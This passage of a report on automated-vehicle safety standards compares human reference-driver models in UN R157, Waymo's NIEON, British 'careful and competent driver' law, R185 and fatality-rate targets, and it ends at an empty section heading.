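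Where its specific rules don't apply, R157 requires the system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Annex 3 of the United Nations text contains two models of this driver, which "may be taken as guidance". They cover cut-ins, sudden braking by the vehicle ahead, and cut-outs, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one.

The first model can brake but not steer. It deals with a cut-in as follows:

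1. It ignores a neighbouring vehicle that stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane, a band called the wandering zone.
2. Once the vehicle leaves the zone, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. It brakes only if the TTC is below 2 seconds.
5. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

The simulated human takes longer to respond than the machine in the cut-in rule, but its response time starts earlier. In the same 3.5-metre lane, it starts when the other car leaves the wandering zone, almost 0.8 metres before the car reaches the point where the cut-in rule applies. If the car moves sideways at 1 m/s, the simulated human starts braking a little under 0.4 seconds after that point, almost exactly when the machine does. If the car swerves at 1.5 m/s, the simulated human starts braking about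 0.3 seconds later than the machine.

The 2-second trigger suited the regulation's original ceiling of 60 km/h, and the annex's worked charts still stop at that speed. On a fast motorway, a 2-second trigger can be too late. Suppose a lorry pulls out of a queue at 20 km/h in front of an automated car doing 130, when the TTC is 3 seconds. The cut-in rule requires the car to avoid the lorry, because the TTC is above the 2.9-second threshold for that closing speed. The model human waits until 2 seconds remain and hits the lorry at nearly 30 km/h, even with the harder of the annex's two braking rates. The cut-in rule is binding and takes precedence, so the car must do better than the model human, who is meant to represent a careful driver.

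The model driver, though, keeps a longer following gap than R157 requires of an automated car. Its gap is 2 seconds, which is enough to avoid a crash even if the vehicle ahead brakes at 1 g. R157 allows an automated car at 60 km/h to follow at 1.6 seconds.

R157 doesn't give a source for the model's values. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, trace them to a safety framework by the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA). Mattas and colleagues also cite JAMA for the 0.375-metre wandering zone, and report that the model's developers made extensive empirical observations.

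Olleja (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, is more critical of the model, which appears to rest on a small sample of people in a Japanese driving simulator, with no direct link to how competent or careful they were. If so, the measurements may be accurate but describe the wrong people. It is also uncomfortable that an association of carmakers supplied the model that carmakers' products have to match, although governments reviewed it and voted for it.

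### The Fuzzy Safety Model, a driver who anticipates

Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre thought the first model left out an important skill of good drivers, who notice that a cut-in is coming and ease off before it becomes an emergency. In three motorway recordings they give as examples, the driver behind began slowing a few seconds before the car cutting in reached the lane line. They designed the Fuzzy Safety Model to do the same, and the United Nations added it to R157 as the second reference driver.

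The model first projects the paths of both vehicles. If the other vehicle would reach the automated car's path before the automated car had passed it, with a margin of 0.1 seconds, the model checks whether the gap is long enough. It uses two distances:

d_safe = vτ + v²/(2 × 4) − u²/(2 × 7) + 2

d_unsafe = vτ + v²/(2 × 6) − u²/(2 × 7)

Here v is the automated car's speed, u is the other vehicle's speed, and τ is a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. Both formulas resemble the RSS following distance but omit the acceleration that RSS assumes. The first uses comfortable braking of 4 m/s² for the automated car, and the second uses its maximum braking of 6 m/s². Both assume that the other vehicle may brake at up to 7 m/s².

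The model subtracts a 2-metre margin from the real gap and compares the result with these distances. It doesn't brake if the result is above d_safe, and it brakes at 4 m/s² if the result is below d_unsafe. In between, it brakes in proportion to the shortfall, and this sliding scale makes the model "fuzzy". A separate calculation from the closing speed detects an imminent collision and raises the braking to between 4 and 6 m/s².

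The two reference drivers can behave very differently. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 108 km/h when a car ahead in the next lane, travelling at 90 km/h, starts to move across. A driver following the Fuzzy Safety Model begins to brake when the gap is 94 metres, and brakes at 2 m/s² at 75 metres and 4 m/s² at 55 metres. A driver following the first model would not brake until the TTC fell to 2 seconds, at a gap of 10 metres.

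The same example shows a weakness in the Fuzzy Safety Model. From 75 metres back, the automated car would need about 17 seconds to catch up with the other car and pass it. If the other car is 1.6 metres to the side, a drift of 10 centimetres per second would bring it into the automated car's path in that time. The model therefore treats a slight drift as a future collision, although the driver will almost certainly correct it.

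*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reuses the model's reaction time, braking rates and 2-metre margin.

### Both models in everyday motorway traffic

To compare the models, Mattas and colleagues selected 99 severe cut-ins, in which the TTC fell to 5 seconds or less, from drone recordings of motorways near Cologne. The human drivers avoided a crash in every case, so a competent and careful reference driver should have done so too. The researchers also turned the cut-in rule and RSS into simulated drivers.

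The analysis of the opposite kind of error covered 243,897 pairs of vehicles that travelled in neighbouring lanes without crossing into each other's, so any braking for the neighbouring vehicle was unnecessary.

| Simulated driver | Cut-ins wrongly classified as unpreventable, out of 99 | Pairs in which it braked unnecessarily, out of 243,897 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in rule | 14 | 0 |
| First model | 9 | 3 |
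| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cut-ins where the cut-in rule and the first model failed to avoid a collision, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s². They did not need quick reactions or strong brakes because they had started slowing early. A regulation that classifies these crashes as unpreventable does not require an automated car to avoid collisions that ordinary German drivers avoided by braking gently.

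The Fuzzy Safety Model braked unnecessarily in about 6% of the pairs. Most of this braking was mild, and hard braking was less frequent than with the real drivers. RSS reacted in far fewer cases but much more sharply. For passengers and the drivers behind, one hard stop for no visible reason may well be worse than many slight slowdowns.

These results call for caution because Mattas and colleagues were testing their own model against its rivals, and they acknowledge that 99 cut-ins without a crash are a small sample. They also set comfortable braking at 3 m/s², while R157 uses 4 m/s², so the adopted version should start braking somewhat later than the one they tested.

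Their version of the first model may also differ from the regulation's. They describe the perception step as a fixed 0.72 metres of sideways movement, while the regulation sets it at 0.4 seconds. The two match only when a vehicle moves sideways at 1.8 m/s. In a slower cut-in, the fixed distance delays the response, which might explain some of the nine errors.

### Thirty-eight near-crashes

Drivers seldom have to avoid a crash at the last moment in everyday traffic, so Olleja and colleagues tested both models on near-crashes. These came from an American study that recorded the normal driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years. They reconstructed 38 cut-ins from the video and radar data, removed the real driver's braking, and kept the car at a constant speed until the model braked. The other car always followed its original path.

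If nobody had braked at all, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

| | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later but avoided a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The first model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked. In the three that ended in a crash, the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model ignores this speed, because it waits for the car to leave the wandering zone and then applies the same fixed delays whether the car is drifting or swerving. Most of the human drivers braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, but the first model did so in only about a third of events.

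The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every crash, sometimes by reacting when no person would. It braked more than two seconds before the human driver in five events, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model seems "neither competent nor careful" and that the Fuzzy Safety Model may be too careful.

Two-thirds of the volunteers driving in the 38 events were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed drivers in the United States, and younger drivers tend to notice hazards less quickly. The selection of events, however, favoured better drivers. The original study found its events partly by looking for harsh braking or steering, so it may have missed drivers who never reacted. The researchers also left out events in which distraction played a part. They think these biases work in opposite directions but can't say which is stronger.

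A more basic limitation is that the researchers selected only near-crashes, so the humans had necessarily avoided all 38 crashes. The comparison could reveal crashes that the first model would add but not crashes that it would have prevented, so it can't establish that the model is worse than people overall. It does undermine the claim that the model represents a competent and careful driver, who ought to avoid crashes that a group of mostly young volunteers avoided. Olleja and colleagues recommend testing future models on real crashes as well.

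The Fuzzy Safety Model's early braking is harder to judge. Olleja and colleagues worry about a car that drifts slightly, steadies itself and then swerves. The model may already have slowed for the harmless drift, so it avoids the later crash and classifies it as preventable, although a careful human would have ignored the drift and crashed. An automated system would then have to avoid crashes that the human driver it is supposed to match would not.

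Mattas and colleagues point out that a manufacturer doesn't have to copy the model. A system could ignore the drift and instead react to the swerve in much less than 0.75 seconds. A demanding benchmark has little downside if the machine has a better way of meeting it, but if the manufacturer does copy the model, passengers have to put up with braking for cars that are just wandering in their lanes.

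R157 doesn't specify which of the two models takes priority when their results differ, or how much weight "guidance" carries. Olleja warns that developers may treat either model as the target and consider a system good enough once it outperforms that model. Developers could then choose the first model because it is easier to outperform.

### Waymo's attentive driver and newer European models

Waymo, whose robotaxis drive on city streets and not only on motorways, developed its own reference driver, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). This hypothetical driver is sober, awake and already looking at the developing hazard.

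NIEON differs from the first R157 model mainly in when it begins to react. It represents a driver who expects certain behaviour from other people, based on the situation and on experience, and who responds as events depart from those expectations. This driver would be surprised by a car lunging towards the lane line but not by one drifting within its lane, so the model does not need a single wandering zone for every situation. According to Olleja, though, NIEON accounts for how surprising an event is but not how urgent it is.

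Olleja describes constant attention to the threat as "superhuman", because real drivers have to check mirrors, signs and other traffic, and can't know in advance where the danger will come from. NIEON is therefore a demanding standard for noticing threats, but it isn't an ideal driver in every other respect, since it still takes as long as a human to respond. Waymo itself chose the standard, although a company looking for an easy comparison could have picked a much worse driver.

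European researchers are working on other ways to define the benchmark. BMW has developed a driver model that simulates everything from ordinary to critical driving. *Modeling driver behavior in critical traffic scenarios for the safety assessment* (2023) describes the model as part of the company's method for estimating how automated driving would affect traffic safety. Olleja distinguishes such estimates from pass-or-fail tests. A model of a single careful driver can be used to test whether a system passes in a given situation, while a model of the whole population, from cautious to aggressive drivers, can help estimate how many crashes and injuries the system would prevent.

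Other proposals would keep a single reference driver but change when it reacts. A study of lane changes on an urban motorway in Gothenburg, in which Olleja took part, defined the start of a lane change by both sideways position and sideways speed. A reference driver using that definition should detect a swerve sooner than the first R157 model and ignore more of the small drifts that trigger the second model. Another proposal would start the reaction at the point where a real driver would become uncomfortable, which researchers can measure in experiments.

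Olleja and colleagues have also suggested using a percentile of observed behaviour, such as the 80th, to define a reasonably safe driver. This at least makes the choice explicit, but a committee that agreed on a moderate-sounding percentile for each of several behaviours could set a combined standard that very few drivers would meet. If a benchmark required a place among the safest 20% for both following distance and reaction time, and the two were unrelated, only 4% of drivers would qualify. With a third such requirement, also unrelated to the others, fewer than 1% would.

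### Average, attentive or ideal

The choice of reference driver sets how much care an automated car must take with the people in and around it. Researchers can measure how average drivers behave, or how quickly an attentive driver reacts, but those measurements can't determine which driver the car should have to match.

An average driver sometimes looks away from the road. One study in Olleja's thesis used more than 6,000 hours of driving data to estimate how much people adapt their glances to danger. Drivers following 0.7 seconds behind another car adapted enough to cut the estimated crash risk by about 25%, but the risk remained far higher than at longer gaps. An accurate model of average driving would have to include these glances, so it would classify some crashes as unpreventable only because the driver was looking at something else.

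Such a standard might still reduce deaths if automated cars replaced enough bad drivers. But careful drivers who switched the system on would make themselves and their passengers less safe, probably without knowing it. People in other cars would have no say in this tradeoff.

An attentive driver is easier to defend as a minimum standard. Drivers who hit someone while looking at their phones are not excused because most people do the same sometimes, and British law and R157 both use careful and competent driving as their benchmark rather than typical driving. A car that met this standard would give other road users roughly the protection they are already entitled to expect from a human driver.

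The case for going further is that a machine shouldn't be excused for limits that only humans have. People forgive a driver for needing three-quarters of a second to brake because nobody can do much better. A machine doesn't need that time, so human limits are a poor defence if it hits someone it could have avoided by responding in 0.35 seconds. R157 partly reflects this argument. Its cut-in rule uses a machine's response time, while both models in the annex use a human one.

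Olleja's main objection to an idealised benchmark is that it could delay a system that is already safer than the drivers it would replace, and people would die in crashes with those drivers in the meantime. The objection is serious where a requirement is expensive or technically out of reach, but weak where existing systems can already meet it, as with a quick response to a car they have clearly detected.

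Quick reactions are also only part of careful driving. Both R157 models, like the official pedestrian tests, start at a preset speed, so a simulation can classify a crash as unpreventable when the mistake was driving too fast beforehand. This matters less on a motorway, where traffic and speed limits largely determine a sensible speed, but it matters a great deal on the street with the parked van. Simulating an attentive reference driver in the Waymo car in Santa Monica at 17 mph could show whether a person would have braked sooner than the software did. To find out whether a careful person would have been driving at 17 mph past a double-parked SUV at school drop-off time, an investigator would have to start the simulation further up the street and have the model determine the speed.

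## Driving competencies that regulators test

The reference drivers in R157 cover three kinds of motorway emergency, but city driving also involves roundabouts, horses, temporary traffic lights and police officers waving cars through a junction. For city driving, regulators mostly list in words what a good driver does and check whether the vehicle does it. A behaviour competency is one ability on this list, such as giving way to someone at a crossing.

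In the British driving test, an examiner sits in the car for about 40 minutes and records faults. A candidate can pass with up to 15 minor faults but fails for a single serious one. The examiner uses training and experience, rather than a formula, to judge the right speed for passing a parked van. Great Britain is now adapting this kind of assessment to driverless vehicles.

### The careful and competent driver in British law

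Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, people commit careless driving if their driving falls below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. They commit dangerous driving if it falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. Inexperience does not lower the standard. In *Nettleship v Weston*, a civil case from 1971, the Court of Appeal held a learner who crashed on her third lesson to the standard of a qualified driver.

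The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends this standard to machines. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker intends it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that nobody is controlling the vehicle or monitoring it in order to intervene. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, which the government must explain in a Statement of Safety Principles. The statement must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Vehicle Certification Agency will take the statement into account when it authorises vehicles, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*.

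The Act left ministers free to set a higher standard than that of a careful and competent driver, but in June 2026 they proposed matching it. The Department for Transport's consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), points out that average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so a fleet that always drove like a careful person should make the roads safer. The department also wants to match R185, which uses the same benchmark, and expects that extra British requirements would delay both the vehicles and any reduction in casualties. It could find no definition of a standard above careful and competent. When it asked which behaviours would distinguish a driver who met a higher standard, many answers also described an ordinary careful driver.

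The lack of a definition is a weak reason, because "careful and competent" has no agreed definition either. Regulators can also define better-than-human performance for particular tasks, as R157's cut-in rule does by assuming a response time of 0.35 seconds. The argument about delay is stronger, and Olleja makes the same argument against idealised reference drivers.

The Law Commissions consulted on three possible safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. All respondents wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general but otherwise disagreed, so the commissions recommended that ministers choose. When the previous government proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.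 Some opponents wanted a stricter standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet the proposed one or that it would reduce collisions.

Potential passengers may want vehicles to be safer than the law requires. In a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, reported in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 36.8% of respondents said they would use a vehicle as safe as a competent and careful driver. The share rose to 56.5% for a slightly safer vehicle and about three in four for a much safer one. The question was hypothetical, and a passenger couldn't tell a slightly safer car from a much safer one by riding in it. Still, the answers suggest that many people would refuse to ride in a vehicle that only just met the legal standard.

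### The ten draft principles

The draft contains ten principles, which fall roughly into four groups:

| Subject | Draft principles | A decision the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and control | 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code. 2. Maintain control at all times, driving smoothly and stably. | Whether the vehicle may break a rule to avoid harm |
| Hazards and conditions | 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards, with "timely" action. 4. Adapt to the road and weather, with "safe margins". | How early to slow down, and how much room to leave |
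| Other people | 5. Behave predictably. 6. Improve road safety for all. 7. Interact safely with all road users, which includes being "considerate" around those most at risk. 8. Interact safely with emergency services. | How long to hold up traffic for someone who might step out |
| The system's own limits | 9. Operate only within the conditions it is designed for. 10. Take account of the territory where it will operate. | Which human drivers to compare it with |

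The draft sets no numerical target for crashes, so assessors have to rely heavily on its wording. Some of it is fairly definite. The first principle includes complying with speed limits, with no stated tolerance, which suggests that a car should keep to 20 mph in a 20 mph zone rather than the 24 mph at which police have usually started to act. But the Act requires only an acceptably low risk of committing an infraction, so some tolerance may still be allowed.

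Under the tenth principle, any data that developers take from human drivers should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obeying the rules. Official surveys have found that more than 40% of cars exceed the limit on 30 mph roads in free-flowing traffic. A developer who applied the principle strictly would have to discard a lot of recorded driving, and software trained on the rest would probably drive more slowly. It could still learn to pass a parked van at a legal 30 mph, because many of the remaining drivers do.

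The department had gathered views on the principles in 2025 and received 80 responses. Its summary of the responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), classifies 11 respondents as safety and road user groups and 7 as developers or manufacturers, but none as disability groups. That is an unfortunate gap, because the seventh principle mentions disabled people. Some respondents objected that the government would rely too heavily on safety cases written by manufacturers, and compared this unfavourably with the licensing of human drivers and medicines.

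ITS UK, a trade association for transport technology, calls the draft a strong and sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. An academic review, *Policy ambition vs. capability*, is less favourable, finding that the careful and competent driver "remains undefined and lacks measurable criteria".

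The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. By early December the government had not published its response, so the ten principles were still a draft. The final statement should go to Parliament for approval in 2027, according to the junior transport minister Lightwood (2026) in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*.

### How the public describes good driving

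The government also commissioned six workshops, two each in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. In each place, drivers attended one workshop and non-drivers the other. The 84 participants heard from experts, sorted example situations and discussed what evidence would persuade them that a vehicle was safe.

Participants described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as looking ahead, leaving space, signalling, staying calm and adjusting to the conditions. They did not naturally think of it in terms of casualty statistics, which most knew little about. The department used this finding to support basing the principles on behaviour.

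The phrase "careful and competent" was less successful with participants. One called it "quite woolly", and another complained of "15 different opinions about what it means". Some thought about half of drivers met the standard, while others thought it should mean the top 5%. Most participants who drove believed most British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did.

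The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that support for the benchmark nevertheless rose during the process:

| Is it a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles? | Before the workshops | After the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

The organisers' explanation of the term probably accounts for much of this increase. They showed participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving above average driving, and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. Some came to see it as a "golden standard". The researchers recommend telling the public that the benchmark matches only the very best drivers.

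In criminal law, though, careful and competent driving is a minimum. Driving below it is an offence, and a country could hardly prosecute everyone outside the top 5%. The two descriptions are partly compatible, because many people fall below the minimum at some point and a machine that never did would be unusually good. But a vehicle that a regulator passes for meeting the legal minimum may not meet the standard the workshop participants thought they had approved.

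People who agreed on behaviours also disagreed about tradeoffs. Non-drivers in Norfolk wanted vehicles never to deviate from the Highway Code, though some allowed an exception for avoiding an accident. Drivers there expected vehicles to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it. Non-drivers in Stirling wanted automated vehicles to go slower than human drivers, whereas drivers in Norfolk didn't want them to be so cautious that they frustrated everyone else. All these people could support the principle that vehicles should respond to hazards safely and appropriately, but still object to how a particular car applied it.

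### Examining a machine as a driver

To turn the benchmark into an assessment, the VCA worked with the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs Britain's driving tests. They adapted driving examiners' framework into a set of behaviour competencies for automated vehicles. Assessors will first use these competencies for pilot schemes that operate without a safety driver. The government expects them to support full authorisation once the Act is in force, which it plans for late 2027.

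The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone who could enter the examiner training programme at the CBR, the organisation that runs Dutch driving tests. Assessors then compare the vehicle's driving with human driving standards in several categories. This definition is much easier to apply than the British phrase, because the CBR already decides whom to admit to the programme. It also sets a higher standard than an ordinary licence. Several people at the British workshops proposed a similar benchmark, based on driving instructors or the advanced driving test.

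Britain also tests the driving of people who want to become examiners. DVSA's *Driving Examiner Recruitment Assessment Drive* (2025) describes a drive of about 45 minutes on various roads. For about five minutes, candidates say aloud what they observe, how they prioritise risks and how they plan to respond. The commentary helps an assessor tell whether a candidate slowed down by luck or because they had noticed a hidden driveway. A developer could provide similar evidence from a vehicle's records of what it detected and predicted, although a policy trained as a single neural network may not produce a reliable explanation.

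A short drive shows less about software than about a person. Someone who steers, signals and gives way properly for 40 minutes has also spent years learning that a ball in the road may mean a child is coming, so an examiner can reasonably infer skills that the route didn't test. Software may drive the same route perfectly and then fail at something no human would find difficult.

A short road test is also unlikely to reveal rare faults. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 hours, a 45-minute drive has less than a 1% chance of revealing it. An examiner would need about 300 hours to have a 95% chance of seeing it, while a large fleet would make the mistake many times a day. The result also depends on the route, and Nevada officials let Google choose the route when they road-tested its self-driving Prius in 2012.

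For these reasons, the British pilot scheme treats the examination of driving behaviour as a supporting assessment. In the three main steps set out in the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), assessors audit the company's processes, then review its safety case, and then run spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation to confirm the company's evidence. The scheme follows the draft of R185 and cites its section numbers, although the UN regulation had not yet been adopted when the guidance appeared in March 2026.

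### What R185 requires

R185 requires a vehicle to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer has to demonstrate this in several ways:

- **Safety management.** The company must have a system for finding and controlling risks during development and after sale, and an authority audits it.
- **Testing.** The company tests the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and has to show that its simulations are credible.
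- **Safety case.** The company's safety case has to show that the system can perform the whole driving task safely.
- **Monitoring.** The company collects data from vehicles in use and reports safety problems to the authorities.

The British pilot scheme illustrates how reporting could work. An operator must send an initial notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious occurrence and follow up on less urgent ones within 30 days. Other reports are due at intervals set for each pilot. Reportable events include collisions and traffic infractions.

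The regulation requires the system to obey traffic laws, which differ between countries, so a manufacturer can't settle this once for every market. A European Commission proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would have assessors check whether a company's tests cover the rules of the road, behaviour competencies, types of scenario and the operating environment. Under the proposal, covering only one of these would not be enough. For example, a test programme might include every rule about traffic lights but never place a temporary light behind a parked lorry.

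A further proposal would require the manufacturer to investigate the cause of any collision involving the vehicle during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's confirmatory tests. If the automated system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show how it had dealt with the problem before approval. A collision would therefore lead to closer examination of the design, rather than the automatic fail it would bring in a human driving test.

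R185 addresses excessive caution by requiring vehicles not to disrupt traffic unreasonably. The drafters have struggled to explain what this means. In April 2026, Britain proposed rewording the guidance to clearly allow normal interactions, such as joining a motorway or waiting to turn across traffic. Either may make someone else slow down, so a literal reading of the earlier wording could have prohibited ordinary driving. The revision makes that reading less likely but does not specify how many seconds a car may wait at a junction before the disruption becomes unreasonable.

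That question will matter in London, where companies have been testing vehicles and planning to carry passengers. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports evidence of vehicles hesitating and making unexpected manoeuvres, which could add to congestion and danger. The committee also doubts that safety results from American cities will apply on London's roads. A car that waits for a large gap may work well on a wide street in Phoenix but block a bus at a busy London junction.

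The guidance on R185 was still a draft in autumn 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists a version for a UN meeting in September, with further restructuring expected. Manufacturers preparing for approval therefore have the regulation's text but no final explanation of several words in it.

### The United States and China

The United States had an official list of competencies long before R185. In 2016 NHTSA published a federal policy that included 28 competencies developed by researchers at the University of California. One was to keep a safe distance from vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists at the side of the road. The policy was voluntary and did not define a safe distance. Waymo used the list in its 2017 safety report and added 19 competencies of its own, including detecting and responding to school buses.

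In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal across the United States when the bus is letting children on or off and the car is on the same side of the road. The company had identified responding to school buses as a necessary skill eight years earlier and had presumably tested it many times. Listing a skill can help engineers remember to test it, but the list doesn't show how reliably the car performs the skill, or in how many of the ways a bus can stop.

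The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an American industry group, describes such tests in its best practice on behavioural competencies as only a "directional indication" of safety and a starting point for further assessment. It also shows developers how to derive metrics for each behaviour. Results would be easier to compare if companies used the same metrics.

Waymo's researchers have since adopted a broader term, "drivership", for everyday behaviour that meets the reasonable expectations of other road users as well as obeying the law and avoiding crashes. This is close to what the British workshop participants meant by a considerate driver. It is a sensible aim for a developer, because a car can obey the law and hit nobody while constantly forcing others to brake. But deciding what people reasonably expect also takes judgement, and Waymo's engineers have to make that decision before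 an outsider sees the result.

At the federal level, manufacturers still certify their own vehicles, and no binding standard lists the driving competencies an automated system must have. California also requires manufacturers to certify that the driverless cars they deploy are designed to obey the state's traffic law, except where breaking it is necessary to make occupants or other road users safer. Because of this exception, the company's engineers decide first when safety justifies breaking a rule. California has strengthened checks after deployment with a law that took effect in July 2026, which lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car commits a traffic violation.

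The UN group that drafted R185 also prepared a parallel technical regulation for members of the 1998 treaty, including the United States and China. It shares R185's main elements, which are safety management, testing, a safety case and monitoring. At a meeting in January 2026, the American delegate said the United States intended to publish the draft for public comment. Publishing it would be a first step towards similar federal requirements, but adoption would still be a long way off.

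China appears to be going further. Its delegate described a national regulation that builds on the UN draft and adds further, more detailed provisions to fit the Chinese regulatory system, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). More detail would leave each manufacturer less to decide. It could also give Chinese regulators clearer grounds for refusing approval than a European authority has under R185, though that depends on whether the added provisions set limits for driving behaviour or mainly concern procedure.

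### Who decides what "considerate" and "timely" mean

Some duties described in words, such as driving considerately, have related numerical guidance. Suppose an automated car in Britain catches up with a cyclist doing 10 mph on a narrow street with steady oncoming traffic. Under the Highway Code, drivers should leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and wait if they can't. The car can therefore be considerate by waiting until it can leave that much room.

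The number sets the gap but not how long everyone else should wait. Following the cyclist for 500 metres instead of driving at 30 mph delays the passengers, and anyone stuck behind them, by about 75 seconds. Most people would probably accept that. Over 3 kilometres the delay is seven and a half minutes, and some would want the car to pull in and let others past, or to overtake with slightly less room. Under the draft principles, the car should be considerate to the cyclist and predictable to the traffic behind, but someone else has to decide how to weigh the two.

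The parked van test doesn't even specify a number for the gap. One developer's car might slow to 12 mph as it passes, and another's to 20. Both companies could describe their car's response to the hazard as timely. In the earlier example with 3 metres of clear space, the quicker car could cope with a running child at 12 mph but not at 20. An assessor who approves both cars has accepted the second company's tradeoff. Because shorter journeys attract customers, other companies then have a reason to copy it.

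Human driving examiners also, in effect, weigh delay against risk. In the British test, they can mark a candidate down for undue hesitation as well as for passing an obstacle too closely. They have never had to state how much delay a given reduction in risk justifies, and the answer probably varies somewhat from one examiner to another. This variation does limited harm when each decision affects one driver, but it matters more when a decision covers a whole fleet.

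Workshop participants thought that government should set the safety benchmark, and were wary of developers setting their own standards or assessing themselves. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of 84 chose independent certification or audits, more than twice as many as chose real-world safety results. But if the official standard is described only in words and the developer chooses the number used to apply it, the developer is setting much of the standard, even though an independent agency issues the certificate.

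Regulators have good reasons to keep judgement in the assessment. A fixed speed for passing parked vans would be needlessly slow on an empty street at three in the morning and might be too fast outside a school. A table of speeds for different streets, hours, weather and passers-by would be enormous and would still miss some combinations. Engineers might also design for the values in the table and neglect everything else. A duty to respond to hazards covers those nobody foresaw, and it allows an assessor to reject a car that meets every numerical limit but drives badly.

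British courts have applied the "careful and competent driver" standard for decades without defining it numerically, and they can consider details that no rule mentions. But courts judge individual incidents after they happen, while a developer has to decide in advance how the car will behave.

Because the right speed depends on context, there is good reason not to set a single speed in law, but the assessor should still know which speeds the developer chose. The VCA could give every applicant the same simulated streets and record how each car passes the van at different hours, with different gaps, and with or without children nearby. Examiners, road safety groups and residents could then argue about whether 12 or 20 mph was considerate outside a particular school. The agency would have to repeat the tests after major software updates. Companies might object to revealing how their cars drive,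 although anyone with a speed gun could already measure some of this from the pavement.

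## Risk targets and the sharing of risk between road users

A regulator could limit the harm a whole fleet may cause, instead of judging how a car passes each van, and let the developer decide how to stay within the limit. The limit could be a number of deaths per hour of driving, or a requirement to cause less harm than human drivers. Either would give the public a rough idea of how much risk they were accepting. But a fleet could meet either limit by protecting its passengers very well while still passing cyclists too closely.

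### Deaths per hour of driving

Alongside RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one death per billion hours of driving. They estimated the rate for human drivers at about one death per million hours and assumed, partly by analogy with aircraft, that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer.

The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give a figure a hundred times higher. According to a footnote, an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour "could be considered" for bringing these systems to market. The figure comes from accident data on buses, coaches, lorries and cars. It isn't binding, because a manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The footnote remains in place because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*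 (2026) amended other parts of the rules in March but didn't change that annex.

The table compares the figures at two scales, a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day and all driving in the United States, about 3.2 trillion miles a year. The last column assumes an average speed of 30 mph.

| Rate | 3,000 robotaxis | All US driving |
|---|---|---|
| One fatal crash in 3.4 million hours (the human rate that Mattas and colleagues cite) | About 3 a year | About 31,000 a year |
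| 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | About 1 a year | About 11,000 a year |
| 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour | About 1 in 90 years | About 110 a year |

At the European figure, automated driving would prevent most road deaths, but thousands of people a year would still die in crashes involving it. Some people would consider that an enormous success, and others would want the vehicles banned. Accident data alone can't settle the choice between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, because the choice also involves a judgement about what the public should tolerate from a machine.

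The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to a draft of the EU rules because it let manufacturers define the acceptance criteria for their own vehicles. The council wanted public authorities to set the acceptable level of safety. The indicative figure only partly meets that objection, since a manufacturer can still propose a different measure and argue for it.

The Union demands much more at very low speeds. Under the March amendment, an automated valet parking system, which may not exceed 30 km/h, must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in its path. Legislators can require this in a car park because driving slowly there has little downside.

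Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets two relative safety goals. Automated vehicles should match careful and competent human drivers, and they should make the country's roads safer than they would otherwise be. A fleet could meet the first goal but miss the second if it drew so many passengers from buses and trains that traffic increased greatly.

### Three billion hours without a death

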